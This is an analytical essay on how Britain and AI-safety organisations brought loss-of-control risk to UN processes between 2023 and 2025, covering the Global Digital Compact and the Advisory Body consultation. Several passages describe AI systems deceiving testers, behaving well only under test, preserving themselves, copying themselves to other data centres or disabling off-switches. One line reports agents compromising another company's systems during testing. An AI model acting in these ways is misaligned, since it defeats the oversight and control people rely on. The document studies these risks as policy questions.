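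Britain was cautious about the UN panel, although Sunak had himself proposed a "truly global expert panel" on AI. He made the proposal in October 2023, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), and took inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel is a UN body open to every government, whereas the countries and organisations attending Sunak's summit would nominate the members of his. A minister told the UK Parliament in November 2023 that Bengio was already leading the resulting "State of the Science" report. Britain was probably more inclined to see the UN's panel as duplication because its own was already under way.

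Britain had wanted to examine the panel further before anyone created it, but did not get its way. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, adopted that September, makes better international governance of AI one of its five objectives. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) confirms that the panel and the dialogue were both established under the compact. In 2026 the panel published the UN's brief on loss of control.

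Simon Manley, Britain's permanent representative to the World Trade Organization and the UN, gave the last statement of the period, *Presidential discussion on new technologies, AI and the digital divide*, which the government published on 3 September 2024. Manley (2024) said Britain was proud of the first AI Safety Summit and had handed the role of host to South Korea and then France. He spoke about human rights, the digital divide and "safe, ethical AI". He said he hoped the Compact would strengthen the UN human rights office so that it could advise governments on technology. He did not mention loss of control, although it was one of the summit's two main subjects.

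### What Britain asked of the UN

The table sets out the British statements by date, including Cleverly's in the Security Council.

| Date | Occasion | Raised loss of control | Request to the UN on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2023 | Compact submission | No | Promote innovation and human rights, and avoid new structures |
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council | Not explicitly | Follow four broad principles |
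| 22 September 2023 | General debate | Yes | Nothing specific |
| 29 February 2024 | Compact outline | No | Nothing on AI by name |
| 14 March 2024 | Joint statement on the AI resolution | No | Adopt the resolution |
| 5 April 2024 | Compact zero draft | No | Discuss further before creating a panel or dialogue |
| September 2024 | Discussion on AI and the digital divide | No | Strengthen advice on human rights |

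Britain clearly raised loss of control in only one of these seven statements, and made no specific request of the UN there. The claim that it pressed frontier risk mainly through its own summits is therefore well supported. The claim that it asked little of the UN needs to be limited to frontier AI. Britain made many requests about human rights, internet access, gender equality and data, and by September 2024 was also asking for more capacity in a UN office, but it made no comparable request about frontier AI.

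In a policy paper on the State of the Science report, the UK government said the analysis would inform the work of the UN's Advisory Body on AI. Britain would provide the report's secretariat, and the report would make no policy recommendations. The UN therefore had access to the summit process's findings but no part in running the process.

Britain did most of its practical work outside the UN. IR Society's *UK ‘Agile’ Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of British plans from February 2024, puts support for the South Korean and French summits first and lists the UN among six other forums. After the Seoul summit in May, a minister told the House of Commons that Britain's AI Safety Institute had carried out its first tests of advanced models before release. The statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*, also reported a new office in San Francisco,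 an agreement with the United States, and partnerships with France, Singapore and Canada. In June 2026, a technology minister in the House of Lords still named the UN after the summit series and the G7.

### Why Britain chose a summit

Neither Dowden nor Sunak explained why Britain did not take the problem to a UN body, but their reasons for holding a summit suggest an answer.

One advantage of a separate summit was focus. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official introduction to the event, says the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, which required a "small and focused discussion" of about 100 participants. It accepts that disinformation, bias and job losses matter too, but says existing international processes could deal with them better. At the UN those subjects tend to crowd out loss of control, as the Security Council meeting had shown, but a host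 that sets the agenda and the guest list can prevent this.

Access to the companies was another reason. Private firms held the models, and Sunak said they had given Britain privileged access. Officials could test a model only if its developer cooperated, so Britain wanted developers to take part in the discussions. But developers had no part in governments' negotiations over the text of the Compact.

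Sunak also wanted the main AI powers to attend the summit. He invited China over the objections of some in his own party, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. The summit would then include the governments of the United States and China, the two countries that produce most of the notable AI models. A UN process would also have included them, but with more than 160 other governments that had no developers of such models to regulate.

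Britain was reluctant to make binding rules anywhere. Sunak said the British answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He thought loss of control was possible only in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", and told the public not to lose sleep over it. These views gave his government reason to fund research and testing, but little reason to seek a treaty.

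Commercial interest also played a part. Sunak said that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment to Britain, and he had been pitching the country as the home of a centre for AI safety. A UN body might have been based anywhere. Britain therefore had a motive to favour a process based in Britain, though this does not make its safety argument insincere.

These are good reasons for holding a summit, but they don't explain why Britain left loss of control out of the Compact. Its objection to duplication applied to autonomous weapons and cyber security, which other UN groups were handling, but Britain never named a UN body already dealing with loss of control. A sentence committing states to study the risk would have needed no new institution. Unlike a campaign group, Britain had a seat in the negotiations and could have proposed the wording. Other states might have refused it, but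 the British statements considered here don't show that Britain tried.

### The governments outside the room

The main objection to the British approach is that it left out most countries. Representatives of 28 governments and the European Union attended the summit, according to Computer Weekly, and agreed the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023. About 165 UN member states had no say in the discussion, although the damage could reach all of them if people lost control of an AI system.

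According to the official introduction, Britain invited a few countries that had "already done thinking in this area". This made the meeting better informed but favoured governments that already had experts. Countries without them could not use the summit to learn what the experts knew and had little influence on which risks the participants studied first.

According to Digital Watch's transcript of the February 2024 consultation, Kenya argued that the UN must have the primary role in governing AI because every state belongs to it and its expertise spans many fields. China wanted the UN to be the main channel, and the G77 wanted it to lead. None of them criticised the British summits by name. The British summit had included poorer states as well as rich ones, with representatives from Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Kenya. Kenya evidently saw no contradiction between attending and wanting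 the UN in charge.

More than 100 civil society organisations, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". They said it was a closed shop dominated by large technology companies and that it shut out the workers AI was most likely to affect. In April 2023 Britain had asked the UN to run the Compact negotiations in an "open, inclusive, transparent" way, and the signatories were asking Britain for something similar. The government held workshops and online question sessions before the summit, but the main discussion was limited to the hundred or so people who attended.

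Although the guest list was small, some invitees were slow to commit. A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023) noted that the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, had only just confirmed her attendance, and that the president of the European Commission still had not.

Britain could have kept the testing and the company talks in the summits while also asking the General Assembly to recognise the risk, which would have given the other 165 governments a reason to follow the work. Britain could defend relying on the summits by arguing that a universal forum would have moved more slowly and agreed on less, and the record of the Compact gives that argument some support. Russia told the February consultation that AI needed no new supranational regulator, and the United States opposed new institutions of any kind.

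## Safety organisations' submissions to the Global Digital Compact, 2023

The UN received nearly 180 papers, including Britain's, in the written consultation on the Compact. Organisations concerned with long-term or catastrophic risk wrote only a handful of them. Three of this handful came from people who knew the debate about loss of control well enough to explain it to diplomats. One paper did so briefly, while the other two asked for safety research, oversight and new UN bodies but did not warn that people might one day be unable to stop an AI system.

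### The Future of Life Institute's own paper

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks and benefits of technology, sent its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. FLI had been civil society's "champion" for AI in an earlier UN plan for digital cooperation. The submission rests on four principles: anyone who builds or uses AI should identify and reduce its harms, cooperation should come before profits and politics, the benefits should reach as many people as possible, and AI systems should be loyal to their users.

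Most of the dangers FLI named would already have been familiar to UN delegates. It warned that AI could set back the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, and that economic or military rivalry could cause "races to the bottom". It was most specific about autonomous weapons, listing automated escalation, use by armed groups, and autonomy built into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It wanted a treaty to keep such weapons under meaningful human control. It did not ask for human control of AI in general, and did not mention superintelligence, extinction or misalignment.

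FLI probably left these out on purpose. In the same month it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and asking whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In the UN paper, FLI tied its proposals to development goals, which gave poorer countries a reason to read them. But a delegate could finish the paper without learning why safety research might be urgent. FLI defined the field as "techniques for building AI that is beneficial for humans", which could cover a good crop-forecasting tool.

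The principle of loyalty comes closest to misalignment, but it concerns people who want a system to act against its user. FLI defined an AI agent as loyal to a user if it successfully serves that user's goals and interests. A medical system should recommend what is best for the patient, even if the hospital or an insurer would prefer something else. A virtual assistant should not favour companies that pay its developer. FLI wrote that AI systems, unlike humans, "are not intrinsically self-interested", and did not consider that training might give a system a goal nobody had chosen.

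FLI first asked everyone who funds AI research to reconsider how much they spend on safety and to build up research capacity around the world. It also asked every organisation involved in AI to run a risk management system. Laboratories would secure their AI systems much as biological laboratories contain pathogens, and staff would have channels for reporting hazards. Governments could require all this by law or rely on voluntary standards.

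The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked the UN for two new bodies. One was a forum where every state could discuss any question about AI, including military questions that existing talks left out. The other was a panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to assess the main problems and recommend solutions. FLI suggested that if the panel worked well, the UN could later design an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to act on AI safety. This was its only suggestion of a UN body that might do more than advise on civilian AI.

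### The Simon Institute's workshops and proposals

In April, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, came closer to addressing frontier AI risk with *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, which concerns the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Over six months, the institute held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with national delegates, academics, companies, international civil servants and civil society. AI governance emerged from them as an important subject for the Compact. The institute then analysed the submissions other organisations had made by 31 January 2023 and wrote a paper on the subject to complement them.

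A table at the end of the paper lists its proposals beside the meetings the institute had held. For example, the institute had talked with a Swiss think tank about sharing AI incidents, interviewed members of standards bodies, and run a workshop on development and technological change with the UN Development Programme. The institute did not report what individual delegates said, so we can see that the workshops set the subject, but not whether any government supported a particular proposal.

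Unlike FLI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance explained the technical problem. Developers grow foundation models more than they design them. The models gain abilities as developers use more computing power, but nobody can predict which abilities, and even the engineers do not know how a model reaches its conclusions. As a result, developers cannot make models reliably follow human values, which the institute called the alignment problem. It wrote that experts feared AI could "undermine human control over critical infrastructure" and manipulate people if developers kept scaling up such models.

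The institute argued that this danger and more familiar ones have the same causes. It said that bias, misinformation and even a system's tendency to preserve itself arise because nobody can see how a model works inside or is accountable for what it does. Tools for interpreting models and stronger accountability would therefore help against all of them, so people who disagreed about which danger mattered most could support the same measures.

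Linking loss of control to discrimination was a good way for the institute to find allies at the UN, where far more governments worry about discrimination. But the remedies for the two problems overlap less than the institute suggested. An auditor can find bias by comparing a model's decisions about different groups of people, without looking inside the model. That method would not reliably expose a system that behaves well only during testing. A government could adopt the measures against bias and wrongly believe it had dealt with both problems.

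To improve accountability, the institute proposed that AI auditors coordinate their work in an international forum, similar to one the IAEA runs for nuclear regulators. It expected little resistance, because it thought companies were eager to prove their systems trustworthy. That may be true of companies that expect to pass an audit, but the institute did not say what should happen to a system that fails, a question that Jack Clark and Oliver Dowden also left open later that year. It also wanted common standards for reporting AI incidents, whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced systems, and scholarships to bring experts from poorer countries to the main AI centres.

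The proposal on safety standards was the easiest for governments to accept. The institute wanted bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to promote AI safety standards that are interoperable, meaning compatible but not identical. States could then keep their own values and laws while avoiding a race to the bottom. But interoperability doesn't guarantee safety, since two lenient standards can be compatible.

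The institute cited Anthropic's Constitutional AI as an example of what companies could contribute, and described it as a set of hard-coded rules. Anthropic actually trains a model to follow written principles, and a trained model can still break them, which is the alignment problem the institute had just described.

### The joint consultation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also tried to find out what a wider group could agree on. Its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) describes an online exercise it ran in March 2023 with 41 people from 25 organisations, including FLI itself. Participants included the Simon Institute, the AI company DeepMind, the OECD, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Chile's national AI centre.

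In the first round, from 1 to 10 March, participants answered a six-question survey. Two were the UN's own questions about principles and commitments, and the other four concerned the UN's role and the participants' knowledge of the Compact. FLI received 224 ideas, including 93 principles and 63 commitments.

For the second round, FLI's staff grouped the principles and commitments and put them on an online platform, where participants could vote ideas up or down and comment. Participants cast 253 votes on principles and 205 on commitments. That is about three votes per original proposal, so most participants must have skipped most of the items. The third round was a one-hour call in which FLI presented the results and took comments.

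FLI condensed the favourites into five principles:

- reduce risks throughout a system's life;
- make AI systems transparent and explainable;
- assign responsibility for what they do;
- treat people fairly;
- share the benefits widely.

The submission grouped its proposed commitments by who should carry them out. The UN would bring states together, set up an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and collect data on AI accidents. Governments would hire people who understand AI and require impact assessments according to the level of risk. Developers would let outsiders inspect their most advanced systems before release, without threatening to prosecute them.

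The five principles do not include loss of control. The nearest ideas are in the annexes, where FLI printed the proposals that had done well. One was to measure the capabilities of the most advanced systems and protect employees who report "large-scale societal risks". Another noted that companies had not publicly agreed on any safety protocols for research and development, although harm can arise before a system is released. Participants suggested considering a ban on machine control only for the launch of nuclear weapons. The idea of an agency like the IAEA, which FLI had raised in the main text of its own paper, appears here in a footnote.

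FLI published only the favourites, without their scores, so we can't tell whether participants voted down loss of control or never proposed it. The survey may have discouraged the subject, because participants were asked for principles related to both AI governance and the UN's 2030 agenda, and urged to consider whether their ideas were viable. FLI's own proposals for safety research, an expert panel and an advisory body reached the final lists almost word for word, but its principle of loyalty did not.

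The survey also found that these organisations paid little attention to the UN. Of the 34 people who responded on this point, 52.9% had not been aware of the Compact process, and the same share did not plan to send a paper of their own. Some said on the final call that they had no staff to spare for such processes and did not know whether a submission would make a difference.

The table sets out the main requests in the three papers.

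| Submission | Risk named | Action asked | Body meant to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Deployment outpacing safety research | More money for safety research | All who fund AI research |
| Future of Life Institute | Direct and indirect harm from AI | Risk management systems | Organisations that build or use AI |
| Future of Life Institute | Autonomous weapons | A treaty with bans and rules | States |
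| Future of Life Institute | Lessons about AI risk kept secret or scattered | A panel of experts | UN |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Models that nobody can reliably align | Independent audits | Auditors, coordinated through an international forum |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Harm that goes unreported | Common standards for reporting incidents | States and companies |
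| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | A race to the bottom | Interoperable safety standards | Standards bodies, with UN support |
| Future of Life Institute, joint paper | Harm at any stage of a system's life | Risk management and independent testing | Developers, governments and outside auditors |
| Future of Life Institute, joint paper | Large-scale risks from advanced models | Monitoring of capabilities and protection for whistleblowers | All stakeholders |
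| Future of Life Institute, joint paper | Machine control of nuclear launches | Consideration of a ban | States, through the UN |

### Few submissions on catastrophic risk

*The Global Digital Compact*, by the internet governance researcher Komaitis (2024), counts 178 submissions, including one duplicate. Judging by the names in the United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, only four clearly came from groups concerned with long-term or catastrophic risk from AI: the three above and one from the Millennium Project, which studies the future. A fifth may have come from Concordia Consulting, which appears to be the Concordia that joined FLI's exercise. Four or five submissions would be between 2% and 3% of the total. This excludes any government or company that mentioned such risks in a paper on other subjects. OSET, the office of the technology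 envoy, counted more than 400 contributions to its online consultation, apparently using a broader definition, and the four would be about 1% of those.

The four papers were also less independent of each other than they look. FLI wrote one and organised another, in which the Simon Institute took part. FLI also helped fund the first phase of a Millennium Project study of AGI, according to the project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023).

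The Millennium Project's paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* by Glenn, was the only one of the four about superintelligence. Glenn warned that an AGI able to rewrite its own code could develop unnoticed into a superintelligence that sets its own goals. He called for a treaty under which developers would need a licence for any AGI. Auditors would have to check the system continuously because it would keep changing, and it should have an off-switch that it could not disable. In one of his scenarios, the treaty lets Interpol freeze an AGI that fails its audit.

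Glenn argued that governments could not wait for proof, because a treaty might take ten or twenty years to negotiate and ratify, and some experts thought AGI could arrive within the same period. This is reasonable even if the forecasts are uncertain, and he acknowledged that other experts thought AGI impossible. He also admitted that it seemed impossible to establish global rules before the first AGI existed and have them keep pace with it, but the only alternative he saw was leaving the outcome to chance. The paper's main weakness as a UN submission was that Glenn had written it for the European Commission, and most of its recommendations were for the European Union.

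Other groups that wrote about AI had different concerns. AI Future Lab's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), from a network of young people, asked for public participation in writing rules, more power for users over their data, and help for regions with little regulation. It did not mention loss of control. The DNS Research Federation analysed the text of the submissions and found that human rights was the leading theme, followed by connecting people without internet access.

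### What became of the request for safety research

FLI's request for more spending on safety research initially gained support. The joint consultation kept it, and two months after FLI's paper, a stronger version appeared in Secretary-General Guterres's policy brief on the Compact. FLI had asked funders only to reconsider their priorities, whereas Guterres proposed that states and industry urgently start a joint research effort to make AI safe and "aligned with human values". He also proposed that states consider requiring a minimum percentage of AI investment to go to governance and alignment, and consider a fund for research on "existential risks".

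Guterres attributed the fund to the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism rather than to FLI, and did not say where the minimum percentage came from. His document is dated 25 April 2023, so his staff could have read FLI's March paper, but nothing in the document shows that they did.

The proposal did not make it into the Compact. In September 2023 the co-facilitators of the negotiations summarised the consultations in a short issues paper. According to Komaitis, they called AI a key issue and said in general terms that governments should understand and address its risks. The zero draft of April 2024, which Digital Watch reproduces, contains no joint research effort on alignment, no minimum percentage and no fund for existential risks. Its proposed fund, with a target of 100 million dollars, was for data sets, computing power, training and AI projects that serve the development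 goals. According to the text published by the United Nations, the Compact that leaders adopted in September 2024 replaced this fund with a request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary ways to finance AI skills and resources in developing countries.

The request for safety research failed between May 2023 and April 2024, before governments began negotiating a draft. No reason appears in the zero draft or the adopted text. A required share of investment would have imposed a cost on AI companies and their host countries, and only a few small organisations had asked for safety research. Money for skills and computing power had much wider support, since most UN members are developing countries. Any government could have proposed putting safety research back, but if one did, the proposal failed.

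More modest proposals did better. The adopted Compact calls on standards organisations to develop "interoperable artificial intelligence standards" that uphold safety, among other aims, much as the Simon Institute had asked. The institute may have had some influence, but Guterres's brief had also called for compatible standards. The Compact also kept the expert panel but dropped the zero draft's requirements that it report every six months and give early warnings when necessary.

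## The Advisory Body's public consultation, 2024

People worried about frontier AI had another chance to advise the UN in the months when the request for safety research dropped out of the Compact. The High-level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report in December 2023 and invited comments until 31 March 2024. According to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, a notice of the consultation, the draft proposed five guiding principles for new institutions and seven functions for them to carry out, including assessing where AI was heading, harmonising safety standards and coordinating emergency responses.

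Respondents commented through an online form in English. *AI Body Interim Report Feedback* (2024), from the App Association, an American group of small software firms, is a printout of its completed form. The form had six boxes, each limited to 3,000 characters, or about 450 words. Four matched parts of the interim report: opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, guiding principles, and institutional functions. The other two were for further comments on international governance and for anything else. Respondents could leave boxes blank.

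Over the whole process, the UN AI Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, and over 40 meetings with governments and other groups. Its secretariat asked international organisations, including the OECD (2024), for comments. Many respondents had priorities other than safety. Davies's *Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024) concentrated on institutions that would give everyone a say, while Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Response to the UN’s Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report* (2024) began with AI's value for the UN's development goals.

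In May 2024 the Advisory Body also asked 348 AI experts from 68 countries how concerned they were that harms in 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Seventy-eight percent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information. Fewer than half were that concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI, including loss of human control. The short time frame probably affected this result, because an expert could consider loss of control the gravest long-term danger and still not expect it to get much worse by the end of 2025.

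### Apollo Research on testing AI systems

Apollo Research (2024), a self-described non-profit, sent a ten-page response dated 30 March. It tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to evade human control by deceiving users or developers. Apollo argued that deception makes other dangers worse because a system that can deceive people can also hide its other capabilities.

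Apollo defined evaluations as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems" and described three such properties. Capabilities are what a system can do, such as solving a particular coding problem. Propensities are how likely it is to do something, such as seek power, across different situations. Alignment includes, for instance, how consistently the system completes a task in the way its developers meant. Apollo counted both red-teaming and benchmarking as types of evaluation. Benchmarking measures how often a behaviour occurs over a set range of inputs.

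Governments and companies were already basing policy on such tests, but Apollo warned that the science behind them was only beginning. Testers needed to know whether an evaluation measured the property they cared about or only something similar. They also needed to know whether a repeated test would give the same result, since a small change in a prompt's wording can alter what a model does. Apollo wrote that if governments relied too heavily on existing methods, they could misjudge risks and companies could release unsafe systems.

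Apollo also thought that testing a system once, before release, was not enough. A developer may update the model many times, or give it access to the internet or new data, and each change can make a system that passed its tests more dangerous. Apollo therefore wanted developers to repeat the tests after such changes and add new ones where necessary.

Apollo's main request was for a UN AI Observatory. The Observatory would help develop the science of evaluations by holding yearly conferences and connecting researchers with funding and computing power. It would also give national bodies, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, a protected channel for sharing what they learned. Apollo expected that many countries would still lack good testing in five years and would need other countries' findings. It also feared that companies would exploit differences between national rules, for example over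 how much a model must change before it needs a new test.

The third function was to track harms, incidents and near misses across borders. The Observatory would receive reports from companies and national databases, and collect them directly in countries without a database. Apollo suggested rewards for researchers who found hazards and, if states agreed, secure channels for whistleblowers. The information could help governments withdraw a system from the market after it had caused serious harm in another region. Over time, it could support a treaty or cross-border licensing.

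This partly answers what should happen when a system proves dangerous. But Apollo's example of withdrawing a system applies only after the system has done harm, and the Observatory would have had no power to demand a report, order a test or stop a release. Apollo kept the remit "light-touch" to avoid duplicating other bodies. It also had an interest in the proposal, since a UN centre for evaluation research would have promoted its own field, but its frankness about the weaknesses of evaluations makes the response more credible.

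### Requests to recognise existential risk

Apollo did not base its case on human extinction. The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* made a fuller argument about extinction. Seventeen researchers at Oxford and New York University, including the philosopher Toby Ord, signed it as individuals. They complained that the interim report mentioned existential risk only indirectly and in a way that invited doubt. They wanted a paragraph acknowledging that many experts took the risk seriously and disagreed about its probability, and comparing it with pandemics, climate change and nuclear war.

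The researchers also asked the Advisory Body to adopt the precautionary principle, in wording adapted from the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The researchers applied it to the release of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. The researchers therefore objected to the Advisory Body's proposal to promote the sharing of open-source models.

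Their most practical proposals concerned emergencies. Governments would rehearse crises, such as an AI system launching cyberattacks or copying itself to other data centres. They would also agree in advance how to respond if AI passed a certain level of capability or developers used more than a certain amount of computing power. These responses could include a coordinated pause in development and limits on deployment. The plan resembled the conditional treaty Mozambique had proposed in 2023. The researchers improved on it by suggesting a trigger that governments could measure, although they did not say where to set it.

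They used most of the last two boxes to discuss the possibility that future AI systems might be conscious and deserve moral consideration. They noted that the monitoring needed to keep such systems from harming people might violate the systems' rights. The point is serious, but it was unfamiliar to most officials and left less room for the argument about extinction.

An individual safety advocate proposed stronger controls in a response published online. The advocate wanted a global authority to monitor the supply of computing power and advances in algorithms, because both could rapidly increase AGI's capabilities, and to regulate access so that no one could monopolise these resources. These aims partly conflict, since wider access to the means of building AGI would give the authority more developers to watch.

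The same advocate asked the UN to recognise AI as a potential existential risk and build agreement on limiting hazardous technologies. Other proposals included off-switches checked by independent experts, licences for high-risk uses, and a ban on deploying an AGI without a certificate showing that it was not merely pretending to share human values. The certificate requirement would have been difficult to put into practice in 2024 because it would have depended on the kind of tests that Apollo considered immature.

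There was some effort to bring in more such responses. In *Help the UN design global governance structures for AI*, Wiaterek urged readers of an effective altruism forum to fill in the form. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI risk, but she emphasized giving poorer countries an active role. One reader asked in the comments for fail-safe mechanisms in every AI system and a reporting scheme like the one American regulators use for the side effects of medicines.

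### Bryson's objection to "AI" as an actor

Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, thought the Advisory Body had misunderstood its subject. *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, which she wrote with her student Barbora Bromová, argued that AI is a set of software techniques and digital services, not a single thing that acts. She therefore considered it meaningless to ask what "AI" will do or to look for a single way to govern it. In her view, the effects depend on what a company builds and how people use it.

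Bryson thought such language was dangerous in practice because it hid the people in charge. She wrote that sellers are responsible for the harm their products cause unless they can prove misuse. She accused the Advisory Body of "pandering" to people who oppose regulation and want governments to think AI is unknowable. She wanted it to delete a sentence that said the science of AI was at an early stage, because the sentence ignored decades of research. She also asked it to stop calling governance bodies "observatories", because people can control technology, unlike the stars. Apollo had justified the name of its proposed body by comparing it with observatories for astronomy and the weather.

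Bryson suggested that the Advisory Body say a rogue system might escape control "temporarily", and compared this with flash crashes in financial markets, which people had so far resolved quickly. She thought governments normally regulate known harms and that it was acceptable for rules to come after the technology. She wrote that the need for binding rules was much less disputed than the claim that AI was an existential threat, so the Advisory Body should support binding rules and omit that claim.

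Bryson's argument about responsibility is strong, and it applies to frontier developers as much as to anyone. But a company can be fully liable for a system it can neither predict nor stop. Liability gives the company a reason to be careful and compensates victims afterwards, but compensation is of little use if the damage is irreversible. Bryson and Apollo were closer on testing than their language suggests, because she also wanted companies to be open about how they create and test their products.

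### The business view that risk lies in specific uses

Business groups disagreed with the safety organisations about which risks to assess. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) wanted assessments of AI in specific uses and large-scale deployments, "rather than the risk of the technology in the abstract". It wanted this approach to cover both companies that develop AI and companies that use it, with different responsibilities for each. The App Association asked for flexible, cost-effective, risk-based rules. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, also called for flexible approaches that support innovation.

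WITSA (2024), an alliance of technology associations that responded jointly with the American trade body CTA, objected to a larger UN role. It argued that regulating the development of AI was "well beyond the UN’s international role" and that another supervisory body would raise costs and overlap with national bodies. It also opposed requiring companies to disclose their models or trade secrets. It proposed that the UN instead study the standards governments and industry were already developing.

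Focusing on how AI is used makes sense for many harms. A model that is harmless when drafting advertisements may be dangerous when recommending medical treatment, and a laboratory test can't fully predict what will happen in a hospital. Apollo's concern about new tools and internet access is based on a similar idea. But regulators who look only at uses may miss what happens before a product has users. For example, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face's systems in 2026 during testing and training.

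### Human rights as the yardstick

The harshest response to the safety argument was *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), by AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich. The researchers at Oxford and New York had found the interim report too doubtful about existential risk, but AlgorithmWatch objected to the report's "existential threat" rhetoric. It traced this language to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, and said technology firms and investors had funded its spread. It feared that such rhetoric would distract from existing harms and that people could use it to justify harm now for a greater good later.

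AlgorithmWatch proposed human rights law as the standard for judging AI. Under that standard, a government could not justify violating someone's rights by citing efficiency gains. AlgorithmWatch said that before using an AI system, people should ask whether a simpler one would do the job and whether the benefits outweigh the damage to rights and the environment. It pointed out that laws on discrimination, labour and competition already applied to AI. It called the Advisory Body's proposed functions "shockingly under-ambitious" because six of the seven relied on observation, voluntary rules or self-regulation. It accepted that a global treaty was not feasible at the time, and asked the Advisory Body to study binding laws that other regions could copy.

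Most states have already accepted much of human rights law, which is a great advantage. It is most useful when someone can identify a victim or a particular threat, and gives less guidance on how much testing a developer should do before training a more powerful model. AlgorithmWatch's suspicion about funding doesn't settle whether the risk is real. The App Association did not mention existential risk in its form, and the other three business groups did not mention it in their published summaries. They opposed stricter rules on other grounds.

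In its May 2024 feedback to the UN AI Advisory Body, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, wanted governance to be based on human rights standards. It wrote at length about discrimination, online violence against women and the concentration of corporate power. It also wrote that some risks are unacceptable and that "risky development beyond a pre-defined threshold should be halted", a firmer demand than any in Apollo's response. But APC doubted that the UN needed a new body, because existing ones already lacked money and political support.

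### How the form shaped the answers

The form's headings presented AI as a balance of opportunities and risks, with equal space for each. AlgorithmWatch rejected that division but still had to file its comments under those headings. The form also referred to "new global governance institutions" and "an international governance regime", so respondents who wanted neither had to argue against the wording of the questions. The form had no question about which risks were most serious or most likely, and a safety group had to explain loss of control in the same small box as every other danger.

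The length limit encouraged respondents to make many short suggestions rather than one sustained argument. The individual advocate offered a variety of ideas for that reason, and used AI tools to shorten them. The researchers at Oxford and New York wrote replacement sentences for numbered paragraphs, as Bryson sometimes did. Bryson also repeated her main objection in several boxes because she expected different subcommittees to read them. Two respondents used the form differently, as the number of characters in each box shows.

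| Box | The App Association | Bryson |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and enablers | 2,346 | 2,965 |
| Risks and challenges | 859 | 3,000 |
| Guiding principles | 362 | 2,992 |
| Institutional functions | 789 | 2,976 |
| Other comments on governance | 298 | 2,473 |
| Any other feedback | 0 | 2,977 |

Bryson used almost all the space available. The App Association used about a quarter of it, devoted half of that to opportunities, and mostly referred readers to its own policy paper. Other respondents wrote papers in their own format. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), by Sarah Kiden and 24 co-authors, is 23 pages long, and Apollo arranged its response around the Observatory instead of the form's headings.

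In its final report of September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body described the UN as a "safe harbour" where researchers could discuss the state of the art. This is so close to Apollo's wording that it was probably taken from Apollo. The report's proposal for voluntary sharing of AI incidents was a weaker version of Apollo's tracking system. But the Advisory Body focused on near-term risks and decided not to recommend an international AI agency for the time being.

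## Researchers who took catastrophic risk to UN bodies, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 a group of former presidents of the General Assembly, meeting in Seoul, said that the Advisory Body, the Compact and the Bletchley Declaration had dealt mainly with narrower forms of AI, and called for a panel of experts on AGI. The panel reported in 2025. Between December 2024 and September 2025 the Security Council heard from four prominent computer scientists, who disagreed about the danger. In the same period, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026.

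### The AGI report to the Council of Presidents

The former presidents belong to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which dates from 1992. They meet once a year to discuss how to help the UN and the Assembly's current president. As a group, they cannot vote in the Assembly or propose a resolution.

They asked Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, to form and chair the panel. In the Compact consultation, Glenn had proposed a treaty to license AGI. After the Security Council's first meeting on AI, Glenn (2023) complained in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* that no speaker had distinguished between narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, or explained why future AI would need different rules. He also thought it was a mistake to treat private companies as the only developers, since governments and rich criminal groups could join the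 race. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes an open letter that had already asked for a UN convention with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI.

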